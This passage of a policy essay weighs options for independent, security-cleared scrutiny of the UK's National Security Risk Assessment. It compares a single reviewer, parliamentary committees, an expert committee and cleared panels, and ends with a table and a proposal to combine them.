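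The Inquiry's body would need members or staff with security clearance to examine plans for a biological attack. Like the Reviewer, it would then find it hard to explain its conclusions without revealing the evidence, although it would have more experts to help reach those conclusions.

### Committees of MPs and peers

Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee already reads secret material. The two Houses appoint its nine members from the prime minister's nominees. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the intelligence agencies must give the committee the information it asks for unless a secretary of state vetoes disclosure, which is a firmer right than the Reviewer has.

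The committee's remit is a poor fit for the NSRA. Anderson noted in 2014 that its oversight was still limited to the intelligence agencies. The Act also allows it to examine other intelligence and security work by agreement with the prime minister, which could probably include the intelligence behind the attack scores. Adding floods or solar storms would be much harder to justify. If the committee reviewed only the attacks, nobody would check how officials had ranked them against natural disasters.

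The prime minister sees the committee's reports before Parliament does, and can require the committee to remove material that would harm the agencies' work. The committee marks each cut with asterisks, so readers can see where material is missing. Publication can also be slow. Boris Johnson received the committee's report on Russia in October 2019, but Parliament did not get it until July 2020, partly because the committee had to be set up again after a general election.

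The committee has long complained about poor cooperation from the government. In 2025 its chair, Lord Beamish, warned that it had too few staff and objected that they belonged to the Cabinet Office. If the committee reviewed the NSRA, its staff would be working for the department that coordinates the assessment.

The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy has a more suitable subject, because it can look at the whole range of national risks, but weaker access, because it has no statutory right to secret papers. Its members have often held high office. Those present in March 2023 included a former foreign secretary, a former home secretary and a former head of the civil service.

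That day James Ginns, head of risk management policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy what was missing from the government's system. Private companies often use "three lines of defence", in which one group manages a risk, another oversees the managers, and a third independently checks both. For a new pathogen, Ginns wanted someone outside the responsible department, with real power, to oversee the officials managing the risk. Independent experts would scrutinise both and be accountable to Parliament, possibly through the committee.

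Ginns sensibly proposed that experts judge the science and politicians press ministers to act, but he did not explain how the experts would handle secret evidence. He also worried that the government was starting to see resilience mainly as a national security matter, which is another reason not to leave the NSRA to the intelligence committee.

Harris told the committee about the billions of pounds for flood defences mentioned in the public register. Harris did not know how the government had arrived at the figure or how it compared with spending on the other risks, and nobody else seemed able to say. MPs can ask ministers about this in public, but a proper answer would also have to cover the secret risks.

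Ministers and officials do not always agree to answer a parliamentary committee's questions. In the July 2026 debate, a peer described the government's handling of an intelligence assessment of how the collapse of nature could threaten food supplies. The government had published a redacted 14-page version of some of the findings after repeated freedom of information requests. The Environmental Audit Committee wanted to know more, but the Cabinet Office refused to send a minister or an official, and an environment minister told MPs that the published version should be enough. A reviewer with clearance could have read the full assessment and told MPs whether the published version was enough.

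### A panel with security clearance

Lord Elton rejected a commission of three reviewers in 1984 because he wanted fewer people to read secret files. Anderson's adviser Clive Walker revived the idea in a 2011 book. Anderson accepted that a panel might bring a wider range of approaches and perhaps more authority, but he thought members who divided up the work might lose the Reviewer's overall view and would find it harder to build the close personal relationships the job depends on. He also thought that strong candidates might not want to sit on a committee, and that the reports could become "the bland products of compromise".

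Anderson was more favourable to panels for occasional reviews of terrorism law as a whole. Governments had used them in Northern Ireland. In 1972 a commission of four under Lord Diplock led to trials without juries for certain offences, and in 1975 a committee of seven under Lord Gardiner made more than 40 recommendations. But Anderson pointed out that Lord Lloyd's 1996 report, the basis for the Terrorism Act 2000, was no less authoritative for being one man's work.

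These objections look weaker for the NSRA. The government has already let outside experts examine its classified risk assessments, so it can hardly refuse on principle to give three or four more people security clearance. One person can keep an overall view of terrorism law, but probably nobody could do the same for viruses, power stations and cyber attacks. A single reviewer would also find it harder to maintain personal relationships with a dozen departments than with the Home Office. Panel members could divide the departments between them, with an engineer dealing mainly with the energy department and a doctor with the health department.

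The result could still be too bland. If one member thought a score should be 5 and another thought it should be 3, they might agree on 4 and never mention that they had disagreed. The simplest remedy would be to let members publish their disagreements.

In 2007, Congress made the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board an independent agency to examine whether counter-terrorism programmes protect people's rights. No more than three of its five members can belong to the same political party, and members can read classified material. In January 2014 the board reported on the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Three members concluded that the law did not authorise the programme and that the government should end it. The other two disagreed and published their reasons. Congress stopped the bulk collection the following year, although Edward Snowden's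 leaks and a court ruling had also put pressure on it to do so.

Readers learned that five people had seen the same secret evidence, and exactly where they disagreed. A single reviewer cannot give readers this kind of information. If all five had endorsed the programme, their endorsement would have been more convincing than one person's.

The board later lost its quorum of three. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, and because another seat was already vacant, only one member was left. In May a federal judge ruled that two of the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court suspended the ruling in July.

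The president could remove most of the board's five members at once, so its size did not protect it. The law that created the board did not expressly limit this power. Members of a British panel, or a single reviewer, would need a rule that ministers could dismiss them only for misconduct or incapacity. Parliament could also require ministers to fill vacancies within a fixed time.

### The Lords report of November 2026

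The latest parliamentary inquiry focused on leadership within the government. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026), published on 16 November, concluded that the UK was underprepared and that the government appeared complacent. It recommended a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, a Chief Resilience Officer at the highest civil service grade, and an annual statement to Parliament by the prime minister. It also recommended that the government publish the UK's performance against NATO's seven requirements.

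Neither the report's summary nor the list of key recommendations in the National Resilience Committee's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) mentions an independent body to scrutinise the NSRA. Williams writes in *Are we ready?* (2026), an article for the consultancy SAMI, that the report's chapter on governance recommends a ministerial sub-committee on resilience and a head of preparedness in each department. Williams adds that the report calls for the NSRA to assess scenarios in which several risks interact, an area where the Lords had already criticised it as weak in 2021.

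A Chief Resilience Officer could read everything and might have more immediate influence than an outside reviewer. McGuinness told the committee in July that his only real powers as deputy national security adviser were to call meetings that people had to attend, interfere with departments' money through the Treasury, and get the prime minister to reprimand a secretary of state. A reviewer would have none of these powers. But a senior official who disagreed with the NSRA would normally do so in private, without the public knowing.

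The annual statement would be more useful for outside scrutiny because it would give Parliament a regular occasion to question the prime minister, who can overrule a department that does not want to spend money. A reviewer's report would have much more effect if it came out a few weeks before the statement.

The government's promised defence readiness Bill may also provide an opportunity for scrutiny. Hargreaves described it to the National Resilience Committee as a way to prepare the economy and society before a possible war. The Bill was not in the 2026 King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for legislation, though ministers said they were still working on it. Neville-Jones understood from another minister that it would come only towards the end of the parliamentary session, and doubted it would come even then.

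Harris wants to widen the Bill to cover natural disasters and other emergencies and to include his independent body. Scottish Legal News' *Lord's committee warns of UK's grave unreadiness for emergencies* reported that the Lords committee also asked the government to speed up and strengthen the Bill and to produce a single resilience strategy within six months. Martin's (2026) *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* quoted the committee's complaint that the government's legislative programme was not keeping up with the problems it had found.

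The Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the main law on preparing for emergencies, is also due for its five-yearly review in 2027. Ministers have asked the public for views, so anyone who wants a reviewer could propose one. Eagle and Hargreaves talked about local emergency planning, the powers to regulate critical infrastructure, and businesses whose decisions might cause an emergency, but gave no sign that they were considering a reviewer.

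### Combining openness with access

The table compares the main designs. The entries are judgments about how each would probably work if it had to review the NSRA.

| Design | Access to secrets | Expertise | Publication | Power to obtain a reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cleared reviewer | Good, mostly by custom | Good on procedure, weak on science | One public report, at a time ministers largely control | None in law |
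| Climate-style committee | Only what officials release | Strong | Nearly everything | Strong, if Parliament copies the climate legislation |
| Intelligence and Security Committee | Strong on intelligence, weak on other risks | Political and security experience | Redacted reports that the prime minister sees first | Custom and pressure in Parliament |
| Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy | Whatever ministers agree to show it | Political experience and expert witnesses | Nearly everything it learns | Custom and public questioning of ministers |
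| Cleared panel | Good, if agencies accept more readers | Potentially strong | A public report, with dissents if the rules allow | None unless Parliament adds it |

None of them does well on all four tests, but some of their strengths can be combined, as when the Joint Committee on Human Rights and the Reviewer worked together during the 2012 dispute over secret evidence. Anderson thought closer coordination could improve scrutiny further, and he asked the committee how he could also help it monitor restrictions on terrorism suspects. This led to a detailed evidence session and the committee's own report in January 2014.

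A climate-style committee could work with one cleared reviewer in a similar way. Suppose the committee wanted to know whether the country could cope with a deliberately released pathogen. Its scientists could use published research to draw up questions, such as how quickly hospitals would recognise the first cases and how long supplies of treatments would last. The reviewer would put these questions to officials, read the secret answers, and might then report that officials had good evidence for some assumptions and none for others.

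However, the reviewer could not show the scientists a doubtful calculation, and might not recognise it as doubtful.

Giving clearance to two or three of the committee's own scientists would solve that problem. They could judge the calculation, but they could not explain it to their colleagues, who would have to decide whether to sign a report based on evidence they had not seen. Outsiders might also wonder whether the committee was leaving things out of its public work once some members knew secrets. It would be better for the cleared members to publish their conclusions separately, under their own names, so that the rest of the committee was responsible only for what it could check.

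Parliament could instead keep the single reviewer and provide a small group of cleared scientists to consult. The reviewer would still write the report alone, which would avoid the bland compromises Anderson warned about, and could name the scientists and state whether they agreed. In 2014 Anderson suggested a more modest addition to his own office, a part-time junior with clearance if the workload kept growing. Consulting scientists is probably the cheapest way to add expertise, and ministers could start it without legislation. But it would not improve scrutiny of the parts of the NSRA that do not need to be secret, which an open committee could examine more thoroughly.

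As well as reading documents, the reviewer and the scientists could watch government exercises and compare what happens with the NSRA's predictions. The government held a large pandemic exercise in 2025 and plans another exercise in 2027 to rehearse its response to an attack on the UK. If hospitals in an exercise ran short of a drug in four days when the assessment was based on a two-week supply, the reviewer would have a reason to question the impact score.

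An open committee working alongside a cleared reviewer would do best overall on the four tests, but it would also cost the most and give ministers a new way to avoid criticism. They could tell the committee that it had not seen the secret evidence, and tell the reviewer that the scientists had raised no objection. To prevent this, the committee could refer any such claim to the reviewer, who would have to report publicly on whether the secret evidence answered the criticism. Ministers would then have to reply to both by a set deadline.
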